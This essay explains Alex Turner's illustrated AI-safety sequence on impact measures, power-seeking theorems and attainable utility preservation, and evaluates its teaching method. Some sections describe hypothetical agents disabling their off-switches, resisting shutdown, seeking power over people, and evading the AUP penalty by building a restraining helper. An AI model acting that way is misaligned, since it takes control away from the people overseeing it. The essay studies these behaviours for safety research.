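# Alex Turner's "Reframing Impact": how an illustrated research sequence taught its ideas, and at what cost

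## What the sequence is and what it argues

*Reframing Impact* is a series of 15 hand-illustrated posts on AI safety by Alex Turner. He published them in 2019 and 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where the risks of advanced AI are a major topic, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for research. LessWrong calls a series meant to be read in order a "sequence". Turner argues that an event is a big deal when it changes someone's ability to get what they want, that capable AI agents will tend to threaten that ability by seeking power, and that penalizing them for gaining power could make them safer.

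Turner was a doctoral student at the time. Daniel Filan, interviewing him for the podcast AXRP (2021), introduced him as a graduate student at Oregon State University advised by Prasad Tadepalli. The technical work behind the posts later went into Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

Turner published the opening post on 20 September 2019 and had finished the sequence by early March 2020. He posts under the forum name TurnTrout, and the contents page, TurnTrout's *Reframing Impact* (2019), lists 14 further posts in three parts: five under "What is impact?", four under "How agents impact each other" and five under "Regularizing impact". In machine learning, regularizing means adding a penalty to whatever a system is maximising. Logan Riggs co-wrote the post on power-seeking and Neale Ratzlaff the one on experiments. According to the opening post,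 also called *Reframing Impact*, the three parts address, in order, why some things seem like big deals, why capable, goal-directed AIs have an incentive to affect people catastrophically, and how one might build agents without that incentive. Turner wrote for a broad readership, with drawings and timed exercises throughout, and confined most of the mathematics to appendices and papers.

### Why penalise side effects at all

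The sequence deals with reinforcement learning, in which a designer trains a program, the agent, by giving it numerical rewards. The rule that assigns them is the reward function. Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, and the probabilities with which each action moves the world from one state to another. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

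Writing a good reward function is hard. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) mentions an agent whose designers rewarded progress in a race, and it kept collecting checkpoint rewards instead of finishing. It is easy to reward a factory robot for making a widget, but much harder to list everything it should not do on the way, such as spilling the paint, breaking the conveyor belt or injuring a worker. Designers can correct the reward function once they see a mistake, but *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out that the correction comes too late if the robot has already wrecked the equipment.

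An impact measure is an attempt to do without the list. It is a formula that scores how much an action changes things that matter, so that training can penalise large changes of any kind. Turner wanted one as a safeguard, and in the opening post he explained why he preferred it to the alternatives. Value learning, in which the AI infers what people want, might fail, and a safeguard that relies on it would then fail too. Corrigibility, an AI's openness to correction, is of little use if the AI's early actions leave people unable to correct it. A quantilizer, an agent that picks from the better end of some ordinary range of actions instead of looking for the best one, needs a starting range known to be safe. An impact measure would ideally need no assumptions about the objective. In most of the sequence, Turner tries to work out what the formula should measure.

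### From impact to power

Earlier proposals mostly scored changes in the state of the world. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested minimising change to features of the state, and Victoria Krakovna and colleagues suggested relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. Turner thinks physical change is the wrong thing to look at. No one would have reason to mind if a cluster of stars that nobody can ever reach were jumbled, though the physical change would be enormous, whereas failing a crucial exam can feel enormous despite changing hardly anything physically.

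Turner argues that impact is a change in one's ability to get what one wants. He calls that ability attainable utility (AU), meaning how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present situation. Some events lower AU only for particular goals, as when a stamp collector loses a rare stamp. Turner calls this value impact. Other events, such as a meteor strike, lower AU for almost any goal that a person on Earth might have, which he calls objective impact.

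Actions also change what other agents can attain. If one settler fortifies the only fertile land, the neighbours' attainable utility (AU) for farming falls sharply even though the soil hasn't changed. If the sea floods a forest, the AU for survival falls for deer and rises for fish. A single description of the physical world would not include these differences, so Turner asks the reader to consider the "AU landscape", the AUs of many agents for many goals.

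Turner uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve goals in general. Money, resources and staying switched on are convergently instrumental, meaning that they help with nearly any goal. Turner backed this with theorems about optimal policies in Markov decision processes, and explained what it means for other agents in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*. He imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. Their identical reward functions don't make them allies, just as two agents rewarded for drinking coffee wouldn't share the pot. Most of what Ogre might want to do takes resources, and Giant keeps its position by holding on to those resources. Few real agents would want power for its own sake, but Turner thinks the same competition arises when they want it as a means to other goals.

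The post takes its title from Turner's conjecture that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." Turner roughly defines an aligned goal as a reward function whose optimal policies do what people want, even when the agent cares a great deal about the distant future. A catastrophe is an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. He derives the conjecture from the claims that people who still have control over the future can do reasonably well by their own standards, and that an AI realistically has an incentive to take that control away only in order to gain power for its own goal.

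Turner allowed exceptions to the conjecture. A goal that makes doing nothing the only optimal policy is unaligned but harmless, and an "evil" goal that values hurting people leads to catastrophe directly rather than through the pursuit of power. He also set aside the dangers of many parties deploying such agents at once. By the end of the sequence, he gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true.

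Both claims are open to question. The one about human control assumes that human values are not brittle. Turner admits that one can imagine an agent for which a single tied shoelace ruins the universe, but he thinks people are not like that, because when something bad happens in one place they can still make things better elsewhere. A commenter on the post objected that "catastrophe" in this sense has more to do with who holds control than with how bad things get. If an AI that aimed to harm people were about to escape, the commenter argued, it might be better to release one that aimed only to make paperclips, though both count as catastrophes. Turner replied that he had never meant that all catastrophes are equally bad.

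A more awkward problem is that the conjecture's wording, "tends to happen because of", is too weak for the conclusion Turner wants to draw, that an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. A patient with two fatal illnesses may well die because of the first, but curing it will not save them. Turner's conclusion needs a stronger reading, on which power-seeking is close to the only route from an ordinary goal to disaster. On that reading, the remedy is to give the agent its task and subtract from its reward whenever it gains power.

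### The formula

Turner's method is attainable utility preservation (AUP). He introduced it in 2018 in a post called "Towards a New Impact Measure", which used a more complicated formalism. In the version in *Conservative Agency*, the agent learns from this adjusted reward instead of the plain one:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{Scale}(s)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

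- $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action under consideration, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing.
- $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for the task.
- The $N$ auxiliary goals are extra reward functions, which may be random. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and pursued that goal as well as possible afterwards. In other words, it is an attainable utility.
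- $\text{Scale}(s)$ is the sum of the values $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$. Dividing by it means that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) is a number the designer picks. A larger one makes the agent more cautious.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A robot must carry a parcel across a warehouse, and its designer has supplied two auxiliary goals. If the robot waits, their values are 6 and 4, so the scale is 10. In this example, $\lambda$ is 1 and each row is a single decision.

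| Action | Task reward | Value for goal 1 | Value for goal 2 | Total change | AUP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route, jamming a crate in a corner | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Long route, leaving the crate alone | 0.8 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Grab the building's master key and cross | 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.1 |

For the short route, the changes of 4 and 1 add up to 5. Dividing by 10 gives a penalty of 0.5, which leaves 0.5 of the reward. The long route scores higher, so the robot takes it, although nobody told it anything about crates. With $\lambda$ below about 0.44 the robot would jam the crate, and with $\lambda$ above 16 it would wait.

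The master key does badly because the formula counts gains as well as losses. Turner and his co-authors included gains with shutdown in mind. If doing nothing leads to someone switching the agent off, then disabling the switch raises its ability to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize that. The absolute values also tie the formula to power. Gains on one goal cannot cancel losses on another, so the average size of the change over many random goals is at least as large as the change in the agent's average ability.

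Every $Q_i$ in the formula measures the AI's own abilities, and no term refers to people. The argument that protecting those numbers also protects people depends on the conjecture.

### The gridworld tests

The experiments in *Conservative Agency* predate the sequence, and Turner retold them in its third part. They use five tiny grid levels, in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. In four of them it earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, and each level has a characteristic way to go wrong:

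- Options: pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner.
- Damage: bumping into a person who is pacing up and down.
- Correction: disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt (which is the task here) and then putting it back to cancel out the "impact".
- Interference: stopping a pallet that was on its way to someone.

The agent never sees the 2-point deduction that the experimenters record for the side effect. By default, it has 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigns random numbers to states and so contains no information about crates or vases.

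| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
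| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Standard learner, no penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The one-step version fails Correction because it barely penalizes disabling the switch. It compares disabling the switch now with waiting a moment and then pursuing an auxiliary goal. Pursuing most goals involves disabling the switch anyway, so the two futures look nearly the same. Full AUP compares acting and then waiting with waiting throughout, over nine steps.

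Five random auxiliary goals were enough, which surprised the researchers and supports their hunch that an agent able to achieve one goal can usually achieve others. The table is weaker evidence for AUP's theory of impact over its rivals than it appears. Full AUP planned ahead with a perfect model of each level, and Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels too if it used AUP's baseline and took absolute values as AUP does. AUP's success may owe more to those choices than to attainable utility.

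### SafeLife

Results from gridworlds with a few dozen states are weak evidence about bigger environments. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder benchmark and noted that methods like AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. SafeLife is a game built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. It has billions of states, and a small disturbance can spread chaotically.

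Turner reported early SafeLife results in the sequence in February 2020, and the paper with Ratzlaff and Tadepalli followed that June. Their agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns. It earned nothing for leaving the green patterns alone, and the side-effect score measured how badly it disturbed them. Random goals over billions of states would have taken far too long to learn, so the researchers trained a small network to compress what the agent saw into one number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They compared the resulting agent with one trained by PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on the task reward alone.

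| Task | AUP's reward against PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, static level, easier | higher | 27.8% |
| Remove patterns, static level | about equal | about 75% |
| Build patterns, static level, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with randomly spawning cells | 111% | 39% |

The result in the last row is the impressive one. An agent trained with a cruder penalty, which counted cells that differed from their starting state, disturbed fewer green cells than AUP on two of the static tasks but earned less reward. With the spawning cells, it usually earned nothing and wandered about.

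The researchers scored the agents on the same levels they had trained on. In a separate check on the easiest task, where each episode could bring a new level, even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than PPO. More auxiliary goals had helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight did worse than one, and Turner and colleagues could only guess why. As was common at the time, the agents were small networks that learned the game from scratch. The results showed that the penalty could cut side effects in a messy world with modest overhead, but the experiment didn't test agents clever enough to seek power over people.

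### Stronger agents

Turner doubted that the formula would constrain such an agent. If the auxiliary goal is survival, a very capable AI might build a device that caps its own chances of survival whenever it starts to pursue survival, and then gain as much power as it likes without changing the measured value. He proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and penalising the agent for increases in its ability to achieve its *own* task, since it cannot get better at the task without increasing that ability. Designers would start with a very large $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent did something useful. This is safe if catastrophic plans incur, say, ten times the penalty of the most impactful plan anyone would want.

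He tried this version only on the Correction level, where the agent disabled its off-switch when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less. The one-step formula had allowed that for any $\lambda$ up to 1. A loophole remained. An agent could build a helper to restrain it, which would keep the agent's own measured ability low while the helper pursued the task at full strength. Turner credits someone called Ofer with pointing this out first, and Armstrong worked through it in detail. Turner largely agreed and had no fix, but he expected one to turn up, as fixes had for earlier objections.

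The formula is still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises it by replacing the $Q$-values with arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

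## How the posts lead a reader to the idea, and the case for teaching this way

Readers of the sequence don't reach the AUP formula until the third part. They spend the first part working out what "impact" means, and Turner wanted them to do much of that work themselves. In the notes to his opening post, he strongly encourages readers to complete the exercises. Some have time limits, because he thinks people should learn to reason quickly as well as correctly.

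The notes include a passage from *Thinking Physics*, a book of physics questions. Its author tells readers to stop after reading a question, closing the book if they have to, and to look at the solution only after forming a reasoned opinion. He compares the effort to jogging and push-ups. He also says that a three-year-old who gets a hammer for driving nails may think it's nice enough, but a child who first has to drive nails with a rock for a year will think the hammer a marvellous invention, because "you can't really appreciate the solution until you first appreciate the problem."

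The child learns from the rock to value the hammer, which isn't quite the same as learning to use it. The best argument for Turner's method also requires that struggling with a problem improves one's understanding of the answer. Someone who has tried a few definitions and seen them fail knows what the right one has to account for. Someone who has only read the definition may agree with it without noticing what it excludes, especially when it is worded as ordinarily as "a change in your ability to get what you want".

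### Marbles, pebbles and an asteroid

The opening post introduces Frank, a robot who searches for pink marbles. Turner uses dotted circles to show how far Frank searches, and asks the reader to consider what Frank would bring back at each distance. The pinkest marble lies farther out than a terrorist, so a robot that insists on the best marble has to search past something terrible, while one that stops sooner still comes back with a very pink marble. Frank stands for an AI choosing among plans, and Turner argues that a penalty on impact would make him prefer nearer plans.

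In the second post, Turner presents three situations and gives the reader three minutes to compare them and "make them come alive". He uses a drawing of an hourglass to recommend setting a real timer.

- XYZ, a robot from the planet Pebblia, values collections of pebbles above all else. One day every pebble turns into obsidian, which its people consider worthless.
- On a distant planet, Iniron, someone is torturing humans.
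- An asteroid strikes the Earth.

Turner then asks how big a deal each event is from different points of view. To XYZ, the loss of the pebbles makes the universe feel dead and empty, though a human would hardly care. In the Iniron case, humans feel drawn to help, but XYZ is unmoved because no pebbles are at stake. Using both cases matters because a reader who saw XYZ only in the second could have concluded that robots care less about everything.

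The asteroid gets a grid of its own. Turner asks how much the impact would matter to the reader and to XYZ, on Earth and on Pebblia, and gives these answers:

| | The reader | XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| On Earth | A big deal | A big deal |
| On Pebblia | A big deal | Not a big deal |

A human anywhere in the universe would care if the Earth were destroyed, but XYZ, a pebble hoarder, would care only if it were there, since it can't hoard pebbles if it's dead. Turner uses this contrast to distinguish value impact from objective impact, then asks readers to apply the distinction to something that recently happened to them. He gives the example of a promotion, where caring about the new position depends on one's particular values, but the extra money is useful for many things.

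### Fifteen minutes to define impact

The next post, *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019), adds examples in which people's circumstances or expectations differ. A traffic jam matters to commuters who are running late but hardly to anyone else, which Turner illustrates with a driver enjoying music in an open lane. He then imagines the sun going supernova. A cartoon Harry Potter objects that the sun hasn't enough mass, and Turner concedes this but continues with the example. The explosion would be a disaster for almost anyone on Earth, while a green alien near another star sleeps through it. If people had grown up expecting the sun to explode, however, the big deal would be learning that it wouldn't. Impact must therefore involve a comparison with what one expected.

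The post ends with the main exercise of the first part, in which readers have fifteen minutes to explain informally why people think some things are big deals. Turner reminds them that impact depends on values and vantage point, is partly objective, and is comparative. He redraws six of the situations at the bottom of the page and tells readers that a solution exists and fits into one sentence of everyday language.

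The examples help a reader rule out wrong answers. A traffic jam destroys nothing and the commuter still minds, so big deals can't just be events that destroy a lot. They can't just be events that surprise people either, because the alien might be surprised to learn that a distant star had exploded and would still go back to sleep. "Events that make things worse for me" is closer, but it leaves out the promotion and the sun that fails to explode. A reader who has seen this is close to the answer, which has to cover changes for better or worse, measured against expectations, in whatever the person wants.

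Turner helps a lay reader work toward the idea by asking why people *think* things are impactful. Anyone can start on that question without knowing any AI research, because the evidence is their own reactions. He avoids asking which things are impactful because he thinks people who ask that slip into asking how different two states of the world are.

The definition comes in the following post, *Attainable Utility Theory*. Slider, a commenter there, had arrived at something "pretty close" to Turner's answer and asked whether the difference mattered. Slider's example was a taxi driver whose customer announces a destination. The news changes everything the driver does next, although no address is better or worse than another, and Slider thought this counted as impact. Turner replied that the driver has learned something but can get what he wants exactly as well as before, so in Turner's sense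 there is no impact. Slider wasn't fully persuaded, and found it strange to treat impact as a feeling. Still, the exchange is about the best support for the exercise in the comments, because it shows that a reader who had worked out an answer could find the exact case where it differed from Turner's.

The same post has a maze in which the reader's only goal is to reach a grey tile, which then becomes unreachable. Turner based the maze on one in the video game *Undertale*. He first included its rules, but removed them because there were many and he found them distracting. Slider pointed out that without the rules, a reader has no reason to think the tile was ever reachable, and so loses nothing. Turner called the criticism fair.

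### The theory Turner held back

Turner doesn't mention the older view, that impact is change in the state of the world, until after he has given his definition. He then admits, "I've been keeping something from you," and illustrates the older view with exploding vases, a tornado full of sharks and a man whose cabbages are on fire. One version counts changes in the positions of particles, and another counts changes in what objects are, as when a vase becomes a red vase.

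Turner had proposed the second version himself the year before. He gives readers three minutes to find at least two cases where it disagrees with their intuitions, then prints the list he made in his own three minutes. It includes losing one's keys, being in a locked room and getting very dizzy. He also asks readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything is made of, and predicts that the bonus will feel just as big as it would with their usual knowledge. He argues that if people judged impact from a detailed description of the world, changing the description ought to change the feeling.

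He explained the delay in the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, where he wrote that people who think about side effects are drawn so strongly to vases and other objects that his alternative "didn't make sense" to them. So he kept vases out of the early posts. When a reader asked how his definition compared with others, he said that the next post would cover it and that he no longer wanted to avoid the older framings.

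This is clever teaching, but it also favors Turner's own theory. Near the end of his argument, he asks readers to imagine that attainable utility had come first and explained all the intuitions, and that someone then suggested adding facts about the state of the world. He expects them to see no need for the addition. But he has already presented the theories in that order, so the rival may seem clumsy partly because readers met it second.

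### What the drawings and appendices do

Turner uses what education researchers call "contrasting cases." *Problem solving before instruction (PS-I) to promote learning and motivation*, a plan for a review of the research, describes these as examples that differ on a few key features. The late commuter and the lone driver are on the same road, and the asteroid grid changes only who is watching and from where. Because little else changes, the reader can see which feature makes the difference.

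Because the characters recur, Turner doesn't have to keep explaining them. Once readers know what XYZ wants, he can put the robot on Earth during an asteroid strike or ask how it sees the world. Readers can also test a new claim on a case they already know. In the definition exercise, for example, the answer has to work for XYZ as well as for themselves. Turner adapted XYZ's people from the Pebblesorters, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky invented, and made them robots so that the fate of the pebbles would seem as pointless as possible to humans.

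The shade of a marble shows how good it is, so the reader can follow a trade-off between quality and distance without numbers or a formula. But readers can confuse similar shades. One commenter mistook the second-pinkest marble for the pinkest and briefly couldn't see why it had moved closer than the terrorist. A vivid picture can also suggest something the author didn't intend. Turner had drawn a paperclip Balrog, after the demon in *The Lord of the Rings*, and felt he had to add a note explaining that it didn't represent a conflict inside the AI.

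Turner kept technical objections out of the main story. The comparison with quantilizers and value learning sits in an appendix to the opening post, which he describes as an exception to his aim of broad accessibility. In the second post, a note below the drawings deals with agents that consider every outcome equally good and so wouldn't care about the meteor. Beginners can skip these, while experts can check whether he has thought of the obvious problem. Delaying the mathematics also helps because, when the formula appears, each $Q_i$ stands for something the reader has been thinking about for several posts.

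### What readers reported

Turner tested the material before publishing it. He asked friends many strange questions to check their intuitions, and he showed the first part to about 20 people. He told Slider that the intuitions had "translated" for them, but added that minds are different. In an earlier note, he had wondered whether some of his conclusions held only for people like him, since some people have no mental imagery at all. A trial like this can reveal an example that doesn't work. But Turner mentions no comparison group that read a plain explanation, so the trial can't show that the exercises taught people more.

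Several readers praised the method in the comments on TurnTrout's opening post. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, promoted the post to the site's curated list once the sequence was complete. He wrote that it had given him a new perspective on AI alignment. He liked the illustrations and the way the sequence had helped him think actively about the problems "instead of just passively telling me solutions." Another reader nominated the sequence in LessWrong's annual review for the "conceptual clarity" it had brought to the notion of impact, and said they could now speak about it much more precisely.

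The most detailed testimony came from a reader who reviewed the sequence as an example of deconfusion, meaning research that produces a clearer concept. The reader said the timed questions had pushed them to try to solve the open problem of finding an impact measure, and that the explanations felt obvious in hindsight. They had since applied the approach to other topics that had confused them, and said the sequence had given them "the tools and a model to follow."

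Readers volunteered these reports, and people who gave up at the first hourglass had little reason to come back and leave one. Feeling that an idea is clear is also weak evidence of understanding it, since a smooth explanation can produce that feeling without any exercises. The review is stronger evidence than the general praise because it describes something the reader went on to do, though nobody else checked how well it went.

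### Experiments on trying first

Researchers have tested the claim behind the hammer story in classrooms by giving one group of learners a problem they don't yet know how to solve, followed by a lesson, and giving another group the lesson first. Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 166 such comparisons from 53 studies. Learners who tried the problem first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on tests of conceptual knowledge and of transfer to new problems (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). That would put the average learner in this group ahead of about 64% of the other group. The order made no difference to how well people carried out procedures. Sinha and Kapur also estimated an effect of 0.87 after accounting for publication bias, but that calculation uses only statistically significant results, so 0.36 is the safer figure.

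This is encouraging for Turner, who was teaching a concept, but the findings may not apply to his readers. Most of the studies involved school pupils or undergraduates, and nearly three-quarters of the comparisons were in maths or physics. Sinha and Kapur wanted more studies of postgraduates and professionals before drawing conclusions about them. The advantage was also larger when students worked in groups and when teachers built the lesson on the students' own solutions. Someone reading a blog post alone gets neither, unless they argue with the author, as Slider did.

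Turner also gave more help than many of these teachers. In "productive failure", the version of the method that Sinha and Kapur favour, teachers expect students to fail at the first problem. Turner's three reminders come close to giving the answer away, and he had hidden the most tempting mistake. The extra help probably does no harm. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a working paper covering 118 comparisons, found no significant difference between problems with such help and problems without it (0.08 standard deviations). It also found no clear advantage for problem-solving over other activities that prepare people for a lesson. If that holds for Turner's readers, imagining the Pebblehoarders may have some of the benefit of the fifteen-minute exercise.

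Research on guessing is a closer match because it compares readers who get questions beforehand with readers who get none. *Guessing as a learning intervention* (St. Hilaire, Chan and Ahn, 2023) found that such questions improved later memory of the answers by 0.54 standard deviations. The effect was 0.62 for adults and 0.51 for written text, but 0.42 when people studied at their own pace, as Turner's readers do. *The pretesting effect is robust throughout adulthood* (Rea and Sana, 2025) found that, among 273 people aged 18 to 82, the benefit of trying questions first did not vary with age.

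However, St. Hilaire and colleagues found almost no effect (0.04) on material that the questions didn't cover. Trying to define impact should therefore help a reader remember the definition, but there is little reason to expect it to help with the posts on power or the experiments. The effect was also smaller, at 0.28, for questions whose answers the text never stated outright, and the confidence interval included zero. Turner's exercise falls between questions with stated answers and those without, because solving it takes inference but he states the answer in the next post.

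Readers who already know the field may gain less. He, Fiorella and Lemons (2025) reported two experiments on biochemistry teaching in *Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?* Trying problems before the lesson helped 367 introductory students with problems like those in the lesson, but among 138 more advanced students, having the lesson first worked better. The effects were small, and the researchers couldn't be sure that prior knowledge explained the reversal. They suggest that the advanced students may have approached the problems superficially because they thought they already knew how to solve them. Turner had a similar worry, and asked readers with their own conception of impact to consider whether his made sense before checking it against theirs.

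It is still unclear whether trying first helps people apply an idea in unfamiliar settings. He and colleagues found no significant difference on problems very different from the lesson. *When Failure Prevails*, a conference poster from April 2026, describes a simulated lesson on standard deviation in which the two groups did equally well on the concepts taught, but those who had explored first did better on questions requiring inference. On this evidence, an adult who attempts Turner's exercise can expect to understand and remember the definition somewhat better. The reviewer who later used the method on other problems reports a larger benefit than the experiments reliably find.

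Turner's exercises were also voluntary, as were the preparatory problems in the university course that *Problem-solving before instruction for learning linear algebra in university mathematics* (2025) followed for four years. Exam results were 0.28 to 0.59 standard deviations higher than in earlier years, but the study had no control group, and the students who did more of the problems may have been keener. The best guide for readers who skip the work is a comparison by St. Hilaire and colleagues. Studies in which people guessed the answers found an average benefit of 0.65, against 0.22 for studies in which people only read the questions. Readers who scroll past the hourglass should expect a benefit closer to the smaller figure.

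## Where the explanations failed some readers: inaccessible drawings, obvious conclusions and an overstated theorem

Turner handwrote many of the sequence's words inside images, including whole stretches of argument. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, cannot convey this text unless someone supplies a written description.

Ramana Kumar commented on Turner's opening post that the illustrated format was less accessible than text, and he hoped that authors who used it would think of a wide variety of readers. Turner asked what kind of accessibility Kumar meant and said he planned to post a full text version at the end. He later edited the reply to say that he hadn't done it but still wanted to. Another commenter suggested that Kumar had been thinking of people with visual impairments.

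Under a later post, on the concept behind AUP, a reader typed out the whole text so that others could quote it. Turner thanked the reader and explained that he had meant to keep a text version of the entire sequence, but he had made many final edits in the images themselves, and the sequence had already taken him "an incredible amount of time".

Turner's handwritten text used color and crossing-out to convey meaning. Terms such as power, impact and penalty were in blue, and incentives, actions and reward were in purple, so the transcriber had to add a key. Turner had also listed things that a paperclip-making agent might do under AUP and crossed out most of them, leaving only a narrow improvement in production efficiency. The transcriber rewrote each crossed-out answer as a question followed by "(No.)".

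Turner's own site now has written descriptions of the drawings. Some reproduce the handwriting word for word, but others are less useful to someone who can't see the picture. The description of the six situations for the fifteen-minute exercise mentions that the robot considers its obsidian blocks worthless, but it lists another situation only as "a white void next to a red frowny-face", so a listener can't tell which situation the drawing stands for.

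This was a fault in how Turner produced the posts. He could have typed the words and kept every drawing, which would have made the text searchable, quotable and easier to correct.

Pictures can also get in the way of readers who see them well. Education researchers call entertaining but inessential material "seductive details" and warn that it may distract from the point. The tornado full of sharks and the burning cabbages fit that description, since Turner's case against the older view of impact would be the same without them. The marbles are essential because they are the example. Similar colors and missing rules, rather than jokes, confused the readers who got lost at the marbles and the *Undertale* maze.

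### An obvious definition

One reader of *Attainable Utility Theory* struggled to see more than a tautology in Turner's claim that nothing can be a big deal unless it affects whether people get what they want. Turner answered, "Well, the claim is tautological, after all!" He said the first part of the sequence could seem obvious until readers noticed that almost no earlier writing on impact had acknowledged that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want. He wanted to show that ordinary intuitions fit together before he moved on to a method, rather than amaze anyone with a twist.

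To back this up, he opened a blog post on relative reachability, which he called a random sample. It described a side effect as a disruption of the agent's environment that its objective doesn't require. A robot that knocks over a vase while carrying boxes causes a side effect, because it could have gone around, but breaking eggs to make an omelette isn't one, because the task requires it. Turner proposed instead that the vase counts because people can't easily repair it.

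One blog post is weak evidence about "almost all" earlier work, and relative reachability was closer to Turner's view than the post's opening paragraph suggests, since penalizing lost reachability already penalizes lost ability. Still, his reply is good, because an obvious definition can be worth stating if people who know it keep working on something else. A researcher who accepts Turner's definition will stop trying to list which objects a robot mustn't break.

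A reader who has agreed with several posts of obvious conclusions may not notice when the later posts make claims that aren't true by definition. Whether capable agents tend to seek power, for example, is a substantive question, and Turner answered it with theorems that most of his readers couldn't check.

### Candy, chocolate and a hug

The theorems appear in a post that Turner wrote with Logan Riggs, now called "Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs". Its main example is an agent that can eat candy, eat chocolate or hug a friend, and then stays with its choice forever. Turner gives each outcome a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and asks how well an agent could do on average across the resulting goals.

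If only one outcome is available, the average is 1/2. With three, the agent takes whichever its goal rewards most, and the best of three random numbers averages 3/4. In general, the best of $n$ averages $n/(n+1)$, so each extra option helps, but by less than the one before. Turner calls this average POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday idea. His formula is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

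- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the random reward functions $R$ come, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over them.
- $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. At 1/2, a reward one turn away counts half as much as a reward now. Near 1, the agent cares a great deal about the distant future.
- $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most discounted reward an agent can collect for $R$ starting from state $s$.
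- Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent gets whatever it does.
- The fraction in front scales the result to a reward per turn, so that POWER lies between 0 and 1.

Turner then adds a state called "wait". From the starting state, the agent can go to candy or to wait, and from wait it can go to chocolate or the hug. Every state gives a reward, including wait, and a final state keeps giving its reward every turn. One reader, ESRogs, missed both rules at first and posted them in the comments to help others.

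An agent that cares only about the next turn compares candy with wait, and each is best for half of all goals. An agent that cares a lot about the future compares the three final outcomes. It can reach two of them only by waiting, so waiting is optimal for two-thirds of goals. Wait also has more POWER than candy, because an agent there still has a choice. So in this example, the move that keeps more power is also optimal for most goals.

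### What the theorem didn't show

Turner first published the post in 2019 as "Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs" and claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that he had misinterpreted one of his theorems.

The theorem compared how much different sets of possible futures contribute to an agent's POWER. If one set contributes $2K$ times as much as another, it is at least $K$ times as likely to contain the best future for a randomly chosen goal. ESRogs asked where the 2 came from. Turner explained it with a city in which everyone pays between 50 cents and a dollar in tax. If the western half pays $99 in total and the eastern half pays $1, at least 99 people must live in the west and at most 2 in the east. Goals are like the taxpayers because a goal whose best future lies in a given set contributes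 at least an average reward and at most the maximum. Turner later withdrew this comment, but the comparison helps to show the problem with the theorem. A city can count its tax revenue without counting its residents, but working out what a set of futures contributes to POWER requires already knowing how many goals favor that set, which is what the theorem was supposed to reveal. Turner admitted that the result was "a bit tautological".

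Shah suggested an example in which the option that gives more power is not the one most people should prefer. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career and still have the option of college afterwards. Trade school gives more power because it keeps all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, two-thirds of students should go straight to college, because trade school would only delay them.

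Turner amended the post and published a follow-up with the college example. He wrote that none of the proofs were known to be wrong and that he would soften the language. He also thought there was "a pretty good chance" that the general theorem he wanted was true.

The theorem was overstated. In 2020, Turner rewrote the post for LessWrong's annual review and included a counterexample. An agent can go up to a dead end and stay there, or it can go right, pass through two more states, and then make a final choice between two others. By any reasonable standard, the dead end gives it less power. Turner draws the rewards from a distribution in which high values are more common, sets the discount rate at 0.12, and reports that going up is optimal for about 91% of goals.

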